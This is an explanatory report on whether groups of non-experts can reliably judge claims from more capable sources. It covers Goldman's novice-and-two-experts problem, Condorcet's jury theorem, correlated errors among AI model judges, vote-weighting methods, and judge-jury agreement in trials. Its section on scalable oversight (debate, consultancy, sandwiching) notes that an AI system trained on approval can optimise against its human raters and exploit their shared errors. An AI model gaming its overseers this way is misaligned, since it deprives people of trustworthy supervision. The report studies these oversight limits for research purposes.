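# Can groups of non-experts reliably judge claims from systems more capable than themselves?

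## What does it mean for a group of non-experts to judge a claim correctly?

People regularly judge claims they could not have worked out for themselves. Jurors decide whether a forensic match is convincing, and paid raters score the answers of AI models. Citizens' panels, usually chosen by lot, hear witnesses and report on public questions such as energy policy. In this report, a *judge* is anyone, human or AI, who must accept or reject a claim (the official who runs a courtroom is a "trial judge"). A *panel* is a group of judges who combine their verdicts into one. The *expertise gap* is the difference in relevant knowledge or ability between the source of a claim and its judge.

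Courts call expert witnesses because jurors lack the knowledge to settle some question, but when the experts contradict each other, the same jurors have to decide which of them to believe. In 1901, the American lawyer Learned Hand asked how a jury can choose between statements that each rest on "an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own" (quoted in Hans, 2025, *Juries Judging Science*). Saks (2023) calls this problem the "expert dilemma" and notes that the trial judge also faces it, having to separate sound testimony from unsound before the jury relies on it.

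### The novice and the two experts

Hand assumed that choosing between experts takes knowledge of their subject. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what else a judge could use. He considers a novice who hears two self-described experts give incompatible answers. The novice has no opinions on the subject worth relying on and no time to become an expert. The philosopher John Hardwig had concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thought this too bleak and listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including credentials), signs of bias, and track records.

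Arguments about the claim itself are *central information*, meaning what the claim rests on, such as the method of a study. Credentials, pay and other facts about the source are *peripheral information*. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) gives an example from medicine. A novice assessing an AI model's answer about an illness may go by its tone or length, while a clinician looks at whether the answer gets the urgency right and separates established treatments from contested ones.

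Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an expert. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that the analogy requires only that an AI system can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. Some of the five kinds of evidence are weaker than others when that source is an AI system.

**Arguments.** Most of an expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot check, so the novice can seldom follow the case to its conclusion. The novice can still watch two experts debate. If one answers every point the other raises, and her own points go unanswered, Goldman counts this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that she knows more. He distrusts quick, polished replies because experts can be coached to give them. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, distrusts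 the whole test, arguing that a well-prepared debater will outshine any genuine expert who is not also a good debater.

That worry is greater with a language model, which can argue fluently for either side of most questions. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adds that AI systems lack the features that help people spot an unreliable human expert, such as hesitation, self-doubt or reasoning that others can follow. This describes a program that reads X-rays better than it describes a chatbot, which may hedge and explain its reasoning at length. But training shapes a chatbot's hedges along with the rest of its output, so a judge can't interpret them as they would a human expert's hesitation. An AI system's argument is still useful when it leads the judge to something they can check.

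**Agreement.** Suppose an expert endorses 80% of the true claims she meets and 20% of the false ones. Her endorsement is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false, so a novice who began undecided should now be 80% confident. A second expert with the same record, who works independently, multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second expert simply believes whatever the first believes, his endorsement was bound to follow hers whether the claim was true or not, and the novice should stay at 80%. Goldman derives the general condition from Bayes' rule. With experts X and Y and a claim H, Y's agreement adds something only if

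P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

Most real cases lie in between. If Y endorses 95% of the true claims X endorses and 80% of the false ones, the novice ends up about 83% confident, not much better than with X alone. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the principle fails in some cases, though he grants that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea.

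Blind followers are common among AI models. Ten answers from one model are ten samples from the same system. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that such samples can agree strongly on a wrong answer, and that a majority vote among them can do worse than a single sample on hard questions. Consulting different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.77 between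 the errors of three leading companies' models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. Mistakes that judges tend to make on the same items are called *correlated errors*, and adding judges does not cancel them. A vote can then be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

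Agreement between models is still some evidence that a claim is correct. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on a broad exam-style test, a check by a model of the same size but from another family was as informative as a check by a much stronger model. On open-ended recall of facts, the stronger checker did better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) found that the pairs of models whose raw text differed most in its patterns had about half as much excess shared error as the most similar pairs. So a judge who wants a second opinion from AI has reason to pick a model unlike the first, but shouldn't treat its opinion as fully independent.

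**Appraisals.** Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts, since a university awards a degree when existing experts are satisfied with the candidate. Levy points out that both sides of a long dispute have credentialed experts. The campaign to cast doubt on climate science, for example, could enlist a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. AI models have no degrees, and the appraiser is often another AI model. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts their wrong answers when it would have made the same mistake. It also underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own answer is wrong. A human judge who is less expert than the model faces the same problem.

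Novices can often check a claim for bias by finding out who paid for it, and the source of funding can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company funding. Lange suggests that AI systems may be less biased because they are free of social and economic pressure. That seems too generous, because the companies that build them have commercial interests, and a system whose training rewarded approval may favour whatever its raters liked. A funding statement would not disclose this last bias.

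Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because a question that novices can't answer today may be easy for them to answer later. Hardly anyone can work out now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. A forecaster who keeps getting such things right has some expertise, and a novice can recognize that without sharing it. Levy replies that working brake pads show that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

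Of the five kinds of evidence, this one remains the most useful when the source is an AI system, because researchers can ask a model thousands of questions with known answers, far more than any human expert would agree to answer. But it covers only questions that someone can check, and judges most need help with questions that no one can. Applying the record to those questions assumes that the system is as reliable on them.

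A very good record also raises the possibility that the judge should simply defer to the source. If a source is right more often than you are, mixing your own opinion into its answer will tend to make you less accurate. Lange sets out this argument and rejects it for AI, mainly because people who defer completely can no longer notice when a system has gone wrong. On Lange's view, a user should defer except in four situations, each of which takes some judgment to recognize: the question lies outside the area where the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something that the system plausibly did not consider.

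Levy's larger complaint is that people mostly use Goldman's tests to extend trust they already have. Each side in a dispute respects credentials from its own institutions and accuses the other of groupthink. To settle who is right, a novice would need to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another, which only people in the field know. The argument is strong for disputes that have lasted for years, but those disputes aren't representative. Levy partly concedes this by noting that when a track record is easy to read, the dispute has usually ended already. Jurors and raters also judge many claims that nobody is trying to obscure.

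### Judging and producing

Judging a claim often takes less knowledge than producing it, and Hand's puzzle would be hopeless if it didn't. A person who could never solve a sudoku can still check a finished grid by reading along the rows, columns and boxes, an example Wei uses in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that producing an answer requires a search through a vast number of possibilities, while evaluating one does not. A judge between two experts can also build on whatever the experts agree about, as Levy acknowledges in a footnote.

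AI models show the same pattern in advanced mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models mark the steps of their own solutions, with human annotators as the reference. All three marked steps correctly more often than they had written correct ones. (A model that approved every step would have tied, since its marking would be right exactly where its steps were, so the models must have been catching some errors.)

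Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* traces the intuition that it is to a class of problems called NP, roughly those whose solutions are easy to check. Outside that class, the advantage can disappear or reverse. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will. Claims that something does not exist are also hard to check. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, asks how you know whether you have looked hard enough, and the question applies to claims that a drug has "no dangerous interactions" or that software has "no security holes".

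Unlike a sudoku grid, a paid expert or an AI system in training may also adapt to the person checking the answer. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) requires a good check to track the truth, use far fewer resources than producing the answer, and stay reliable when the source optimises against it. The paper argues that only formal settings, such as proof-checking software and the rules of games, now offer such checks, and that human raters fail when the source optimises against them hard enough.

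### One verdict from many judges

A panel can vote, with each judge deciding alone, or it can use *deliberation*, in which the judges discuss the claim before reaching a verdict. Juries deliberate and then vote. Voting separately prevents one judge's mistake from influencing the others, which helps as long as they do not all go wrong on the same claims. In discussion, a member who alone has noticed a flaw can show it to the rest, but a confident member can spread an error just as easily. Goldman's condition for useful agreement applies to panel members too. A judge's agreement with a colleague adds evidence if the judge has tried and failed to refute the colleague's reasons, but not if the judge merely goes along.

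### Measuring accuracy

The most direct way to score a judge or a panel is to compare their answers with *ground truth*, the correct answer as researchers know it independently of the judges being tested. Researchers can use mathematics problems with known solutions, or plant a flaw in a study and see who notices. But ground truth is available only for questions that somebody can already settle. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) admit in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a method that does well on such questions may do less well on questions where nobody knows the answer.

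Researchers can also score non-experts by comparing their judgments with experts' judgments. This method counts experts' mistakes as correct answers, and it gives no score when experts disagree. Matching experts may also be a higher standard than the task requires. Hans argues that jurors need to understand expert testimony only well enough to apply it to the facts of the case.

The correct verdict in a trial is rarely known, and Hans notes that many trials have no single correct one. Researchers have therefore asked trial judges how they would have decided the same cases. In the classic American study, the judges agreed with the jury 78% of the time. This agreement rate is a weaker measure of accuracy than it seems. If the judges were right 90% of the time and there were only two possible verdicts, the jury could have been right anywhere from 68% to 88% of the time, depending on how often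 judge and jury made the same mistake.

Even a score against ground truth can mislead if the source is usually right. Sudhir and colleagues imagine a scheme called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the AI system says. If 90 of the system's 100 answers are correct, this judge is 90% accurate but provides no oversight. A judge who catches five of the ten wrong answers but also rejects nine correct ones is only 86% accurate, yet she halves the number of *false acceptances* (approvals of wrong claims). She is the better supervisor when a wrong answer could do serious harm.

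Unlike the trusting judge, she has *sensitivity*, meaning that she believes sound claims more than flawed ones. Doubting every claim more does not by itself make a judge more sensitive, as an invented example with 100 sound and 100 flawed claims shows.

| The judge | Sound claims accepted | Flawed claims accepted | Correct verdicts out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 60 | 120 |
| After a general warning about bad science | 60 | 40 | 120 |
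| After learning to spot the flaw | 80 | 40 | 140 |

The warning cuts false acceptances from 60 to 40 but also makes the judge reject 20 more sound claims, so the judge is right exactly as often as before. An experimenter who tested only flawed claims would miss the additional rejections and call the warning a success.

Sudhir and colleagues build a related measure for AI supervision, the *agent score difference*, which compares how much a judge believes a system arguing for the true answer with how much the judge believes one arguing for the false answer. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference of the logarithms is about 0.29. Blanket doubt can raise this score because it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. At 0.6 and 0.4, for example, it is 0.41. In practice, they prefer a version with squared errors, which equals twice the plain gap between the probabilities, or 0.4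 in both cases.

### Supervising AI systems

Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. This depends on the raters' ability to tell good answers from bad, which becomes doubtful once the model is more capable than they are. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let weaker judges supervise more capable AI systems. Many of these methods rely on judging an answer being easier than producing one. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a large program. A person will struggle to find its bugs, but can more easily check whether a possible bug flagged by a second model is real.

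*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to test oversight methods, called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which the model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts score the result at the end.

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. This deliberately recreates Goldman's situation, in the hope that each system will expose false statements by the other that the judge could not have found alone. Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In random consultancy, that answer is wrong half the time. In "open" consultancy, the system chooses which answer to argue for. If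 debate beats random consultancy, this may show little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. A good score under open consultancy may reflect only how often today's models choose the right answer.

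## When does adding more judges make the verdict more accurate?

Several non-experts voting by majority can judge a claim better than one non-expert alone. In 1785, the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out when this happens. His jury theorem is the usual reason for expecting a panel to be more accurate than its members, but its assumptions often fail in practice. Under some conditions, each additional judge makes the majority less likely to be right.

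### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that an odd number of judges, n, vote on whether a claim is true, and that each is right with probability p. A majority needs at least m = (n + 1)/2 votes. The probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h), summed over h from m to n,

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick h judges out of n. Take three judges who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 such judges the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%. As the panel grows, it approaches 100%.

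By the same formula, adding judges makes the majority less accurate when each judge is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of a panel of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 about 2%. So the theorem supports enlarging a panel only if its members are right more than half the time on the claims in question.

*Proving a distribution-free generalization of the Condorcet jury theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) lists five assumptions behind the theorem: the judges choose independently, all judges are equally accurate, a simple majority decides, exactly one of two alternatives is correct, and each alternative is equally likely to be correct before anyone votes.

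P(n) is the panel's accuracy before the votes are in. Afterwards, under the same assumptions, only the margin matters. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d).

Opposing votes cancel, and each vote in the majority's lead multiplies the odds that the majority is right by p/(1 − p), where p is each judge's chance of being right. Each independent expert's endorsement multiplied the odds in the same way in Goldman's problem. A panel of 14 judges who are each right 70% of the time is right 93.8% of the time overall, but 84.5% of the time when it splits 8–6. A 2–0 or 51–49 majority of such judges is also right 84.5% of the time, because the lead is still two votes. People who rely on a panel therefore need to know the vote count as well as the verdict.

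### Why an average above 50% is not enough

A weaker condition than Condorcet's, that judges be right more than half the time on average, may be enough, depending on what the average is taken over.

Judges' average accuracy can hide large differences between them, which can make the majority less accurate. Owen and colleagues give the example of a panel with one member who is always right and two who are each right 28% of the time. The average is 52%, but the majority is right only 48.2% of the time, because the good judge needs at least one of the others to agree. Differences can also help. *More, better or different?* (2024) cites a theorem by Wassily Hoeffding on which mix of judges is best for a given average. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time have a majority that is right 78.4% of the time. Two perfect judges and one who is right 10% of the time have the same average, but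 their majority is always right.

Owen and colleagues proved that the majority verdict of a very large panel of independent judges is almost certain to be right if their average accuracy is above 50%, even if some judges are much weaker than others. Most panels are much smaller, and adding weaker judges to them can make the verdict less accurate. If two judges who are each right 60% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time, and the three take a majority vote, accuracy falls from 90% to 79%. A panel made up only of the weaker judges would need about 40 of them to reach 90%.

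Average accuracy across claims can be misleading even when all judges are equally good, and adding judges doesn't fix this. Suppose every judge is right 90% of the time on half of the claims and 30% of the time on the other half, perhaps because the wrong answers to those sound better. Each judge is right 60% of the time overall, as in Condorcet's favourable case. But a majority of three is right on 97.2% of the easy claims and 21.6% of the hard ones, which averages to 59.4%. With 11 judges, the average falls to 54%. The majority of a very large panel is right on almost all the easy claims and almost none of the hard ones, so it is right about half the time, less often than a single judge picked at random.

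A different set of judges could also average 60% by being right 75% of the time on four-fifths of the claims and never right on the remaining fifth. A majority vote of a very large panel of these judges would be right on 80% of the claims. An experimenter who knows only that individual judges average 60% can therefore predict very little about how a large panel of them would do.

A theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), gives a condition under which larger panels are still more accurate. Judges can be right less than half the time on some claims, but claims they get right 70% of the time must be at least as common as claims they get right 30% of the time, and the same must hold for 90% and 10% and every other pair equally far from 50%. The example with 90% and 30% fails because it has no claims at 70% to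 balance those at 30%. When the condition holds, accuracy rises with the size of the panel, but usually to a limit below 100%. The limit is the share of claims on which each judge is more likely right than wrong, plus half the share on which each judge is right exactly 50% of the time.

The important number for supervising AI is therefore how often a claim misleads most of the judges, which is harder to measure than their average accuracy. This rate may also change, since training a system on their approval can push it towards errors that the judges share.

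### Correlated errors and the effective number of judges

The judges in these examples never talk to each other, but their errors are correlated because they find the same claims hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a secret ballot does not prevent this, because judges may have seen the same witness, learned the same method or sat in the same overheated room. If one judge goes wrong, it is more likely that something misled the others too.

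*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that as such a jury grows, its accuracy converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence is misleading in 5% of cases, a jury of a million competent people will be wrong in about 5% of cases. If "beyond reasonable doubt" requires more certainty than the evidence can support, no jury, however large, can meet that standard. Lay panels that judge an AI system are in a similar position when their main shared evidence is the system's own explanation.

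A common way to express the cost of correlated errors is the *effective number of judges*. Let r be the average correlation between the errors of two judges, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always go wrong together. If a single vote has variance v, the average of n votes has variance v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For independent judges it would be v/n. So n correlated judges give an average as precise as that of

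n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. At r = 0.2, ten judges are worth about 3.6 independent judges and a hundred are worth 4.8. As n grows, the number approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no panel is worth more than five.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared the majority vote of nine AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the best single model among them. The models, from seven developers, had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the most common label from 100 people as the correct answer for each item. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models was 0.39. At that correlation, nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and a larger panel of similar models could not exceed 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8%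 for the best single model and about 94% for simulated independent judges with the same individual error patterns. On two further datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Even when all nine models gave the same answer, as they did on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli would expect about 0.02% from independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation slightly, to 0.46.

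People did better in the same study. Ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset. But the comparison favors people because the majority of human labels also served as the answer key, so a mistake made by most people counted as correct. The study therefore doesn't measure how often a lay panel would share an error about something that none of its members understands.

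The effective number measures how precise the average vote is, but a precise average can still be on the wrong side of 50%. The two sets of judges in the previous section who average 60% have the same correlation, 0.375, so they have the same effective number at any panel size. Yet the majority vote of a very large panel is right on half of the claims with one set and on 80% with the other.

Even low correlations between judges can make a panel much less accurate. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) traces a line of models in which each judge copies an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise decides alone. Suppose everyone, including the leader, is right 60% of the time, and each judge copies the leader on one claim in five. The correlation between two judges is only 0.04, which would allow a panel worth up to 25 independent judges. But when the leader is wrong, each of the others is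 right only 48% of the time (60% of the four-fifths of claims they judge alone). A majority of 101 judges is right about 74% of the time, compared with 98% if nobody copied. As the panel grows further, its accuracy falls toward 60%, the same as the leader's.

### What diversity can and cannot repair

Some correlation between judges is harmless if it fades as the panel grows. Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that the majority in a large group still converges on the correct answer if the average correlation is small enough. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, extended this to many other voting rules, provided the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero as the group grows. This can happen in a large social network where each person has few contacts, but not when everyone relies on one source, because adding judges then doesn't reduce the average covariance.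 Pivato also notes a result by David Estlund that opinion leaders can sometimes improve a majority's reliability, which makes sense if the leader knows more than the followers.

Diversity helps by making judges wrong on different claims. If three judges are each right on two-thirds of all claims and all fail on the same third, the majority is right 67% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 74% of the time. If each fails on a different third, two of them are right on every claim, so the majority is always right.

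It is hard to choose judges who make different mistakes, because visible differences between judges are a poor guide. In Kohli's panel, pairs of models from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most similar pairs were all from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. However, *Making better decisions in groups* cites studies in which a majority of independent dermatologists diagnosed cancer more accurately than the best individual among them, so at least some panels of trained people make different enough mistakes.

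Halving the correlation between judges in Kohli's panel would raise its effective number of judges from 2.2 to 3.5, which Kohli estimates would close about half the gap to independent judges. But diversity can't add knowledge that no judge has, and independence makes the majority less accurate on claims that mislead most judges. If each judge has a 30% chance of being right about a claim, a majority of 11 independent judges has only an 8% chance. To do better on such claims, the panel needs new evidence or members who can see through the misleading evidence.

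### Giving some judges more weight

If a few members do see through it, the panel could give their votes more weight. The question is how much more. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weights for judges whose errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed. With two options, a judge who is right with probability p should have the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

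A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The stronger judge therefore outvotes five of the weaker ones but not six. A judge at 50% gets no weight, and one at 40% gets a negative weight, so their vote for one side counts for the other. If everyone is equally accurate, the formula reduces to a majority vote. No other way of combining the votes has a higher expected accuracy under these assumptions.

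Rough weights on judges' votes can be enough in principle. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) proves that an arbitrary sequence of independent voters almost surely fails to converge on the correct answer, but that they do converge if their votes are given weights correlated with competence, even imperfectly.

The natural way to weight judges is by their accuracy on questions with known answers. Like the track records in Goldman's list, that accuracy may not carry over to claims that no one can check, and weighting by it does little when the whole panel makes the same mistakes. Kohli weighted the AI judges by their accuracy on other items in the same dataset, which is about as favourable a test as one could design, and the panel's score rose only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

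A method that the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979 estimates each judge's accuracy from patterns of agreement among the judges, without an answer key. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and uses them to estimate how often each judge makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those estimates to weight the votes and revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

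How often judges agree carries information about how accurate they are. Suppose that judges A, B and C are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent errors. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so A and B agree on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the questions. A and C agree on 58%, and B and C on 54%. Someone who knew only these three agreement rates could narrow the judges' accuracies down to two possibilities, either the true ones or 10%, 30% and 40%. Choosing the true ones requires assuming that the judges are better than chance, which is in doubt when a panel judges claims beyond its members' abilities.

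Correlated errors can make the method rate worse judges above better ones. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, as before, while B and C always vote alike and are right 60% of the time. A agrees with each of them on 58% of the questions, and they agree with each other on 100%. The same backward calculation now gives estimated accuracies of 100% for B and C and 58% for A. Kohli's results show a mild form of this problem. On the main dataset, Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a plain majority vote. Across all the datasets, neither that method nor accuracy weighting closed more than 11% of the gap to independent judges.

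Ai and colleagues are more optimistic. They also estimate accuracies from agreement between AI models, and their weighted votes consistently beat a majority vote on two standard benchmarks and a maternal-health dataset. The two results are compatible, because a method can reliably beat a majority vote and still recover only a small part of the accuracy lost to correlation.

**Confidence.** A panel could instead ask each judge how sure they are and give confident votes more weight. This requires no track record and no other questions. When the majority is wrong, it corrects the verdict only if the judges who are right are confident enough, compared with the rest, to outweigh them. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) argue in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* that this condition often fails, and that even perfectly rational judges can't fix the problem by reporting their confidence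 more carefully.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Prelec and his co-authors asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, presumably because they knew it as a large and historic city. The minority who knew that the capital is Harrisburg were outvoted, and weighting the votes by confidence didn't help because the minority were not much more confident than the majority. Most people also said yes when asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and in that case they were right.

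Their solution is to ask each person for a vote and a prediction of how others will vote, then pick the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. For Philadelphia, yes voters expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while no voters expected to be in the minority. On average, people predicted more yes votes than there were, so "no" was *surprisingly popular*.

The paper's model of the two questions shows why this should work. In the model, 67% of people vote yes if Philadelphia is not the capital, and 95% do if it is. People know both figures but not which case they are in. Someone who votes yes and is 67% confident predicts a weighted average, 0.67 × 95% + 0.33 × 67%, or about 86% yes votes. Someone who votes no and is 83% confident predicts about 71%. Every prediction falls between 67% and 95%, so the average prediction must be higher than the actual yes vote of 67%. For the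 Columbia question, 67% vote yes if it is the capital and 17% if it is not, so the predictions are lower than the actual vote.

| In the model | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
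| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Because the two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but different correct answers, no formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. Prelec and colleagues prove that this limitation is general. They also prove that, with ideal respondents and an unlimited sample, their rule always picks the answer that the available evidence supports best.

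They tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no judgments. Groups of students and other volunteers judged 50 statements about state capitals, online workers answered 80 trivia questions, 25 dermatologists decided whether 80 skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and students estimated the prices of 90 artworks. Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

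The benefit varied a lot with the subject. The rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on trivia, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split, which left the rule little to correct. It was particularly useful for expensive art. An average professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

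The choice of questions favoured the new rule. Each statement about a capital named the state's most populous city, which people often mistake for the capital, as they do with Philadelphia. For the trivia, the researchers used earlier tests to select a set of questions on which the majority was wrong about half the time. The overall figure of 21.3% therefore shows that the rule can correct a mistaken majority, but not how much it would improve verdicts on an ordinary mix of claims.

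Forecasts are a fairer test, since nobody can pick them for having a misled majority. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three preregistered studies and got much smaller gains:

| Forecasters and events | Majority vote | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 216 football games | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
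| The top fifth of those students on a football quiz | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Online workers, 110 US election races | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Those workers with a perfect score on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| Mostly basketball and betting fans, 465 basketball games | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

Among people who knew the subject, the rule came first every time, but it beat the majority vote by only 2.5 football games, 3.5 election races and 6.5 basketball games. It did worse than the majority vote among students in general, and also among the online workers who merely rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics (71.8% against 77.3%). So a panel using the rule should test its members' knowledge rather than rely on their own ratings of it.

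These results fit the rule's assumptions that an informed minority knows better than the majority, that it is large enough to show up in the vote, and that the average prediction underestimates its size. In the model, the last condition holds because everyone knows how people would vote if the claim were true and if it were false. Real judges have only a rough idea of this, especially on an unfamiliar subject. If they can't predict the vote and guess an even split, the rule gives much the same verdicts as a majority vote.

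The rule can also favour a misinformed minority as if it were an informed one. Suppose 20% of a panel reject a sound medical claim because of a rumour, and the panel on average expects only 10% to reject it. Rejection is then surprisingly popular, so the rule selects it, even though the other 80% are right. Ideal respondents would never produce this pattern, but people who believe a rumour often know that most others don't.

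AI models seem to gain less from the rule than people do. Ai and colleagues replaced the predictions with estimates based on how often the models' answers coincide. They proved that the correct answer's expected lead is then no larger under the rule than under a majority vote. They suggest that capable models have fewer of the systematic biases that the rule exploits in people. However, their main proof assumes that the models' errors are independent given the correct answer, and the errors in Kohli's panel were far from independent.

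## How well do real juries follow expert evidence?

Because the correct verdict in a trial is rarely known, researchers have studied how juries handle expert evidence by comparing juries with trial judges, recording what jurors ask and discuss, reviewing individual trials, and testing mock jurors on an expert's testimony. They have found that jurors work hard to understand expert evidence and take in much of it, but do less well at resolving technical points on which experts disagree.

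### Agreement with trial judges

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's classic study *The American Jury* (1966) found that trial judges and juries agreed in 78% of trials. It covered 3,576 criminal trials from the 1950s and 555 trial judges. The jury acquitted a defendant whom the judge would have convicted in 19% of trials, and convicted one whom the judge would have acquitted in only 3%.

*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) partly repeated the study with 318 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. The researchers asked trial judges to write down their own verdict before the jury returned. Judge and jury agreed in 75% of trials, and the disagreement was again lopsided, at 19% against 6%. Agreement ranged from 64% in Washington to 89% in the Phoenix area, though the mix of cases that go to trial also differs by location.

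Trial judges and juries both convict most defendants, so they would often agree by chance. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) puts chance agreement at 62% in both studies. Excluding trials with hung juries, actual agreement was 80% in the older study and 77% in the newer one.

Spencer also uses the rate of agreement between trial judges and juries to estimate their accuracy. If judge and jury are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Assuming both are right more often than not, an agreement rate of 77% gives p ≈ 87%, and 80% gives p ≈ 89%.

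Spencer thinks these figures are probably too high. Trial judges are likely to be at least as accurate as juries, and both hear the same testimony, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. The estimate of jury accuracy falls to 82% if shared mistakes add 6.5 percentage points to the agreement rate in the newer study, and to 78% if they add 11.5 points.

Some disagreement between judges and juries has little to do with how well juries understand the evidence. Eisenberg and colleagues found that juries needed stronger evidence than judges to convict. When trial judges rated the evidence at the midpoint of a seven-point scale, they would have convicted about 65% of the time, while juries convicted about 50% of the time. Kalven and Zeisel also suspected that juries let their own values decide close cases. Farrell and Givelber (2010), in *Liberation Reconsidered*, describe this as the idea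 that close evidence "liberates" a jury from the law.

### Does disagreement rise with complexity?

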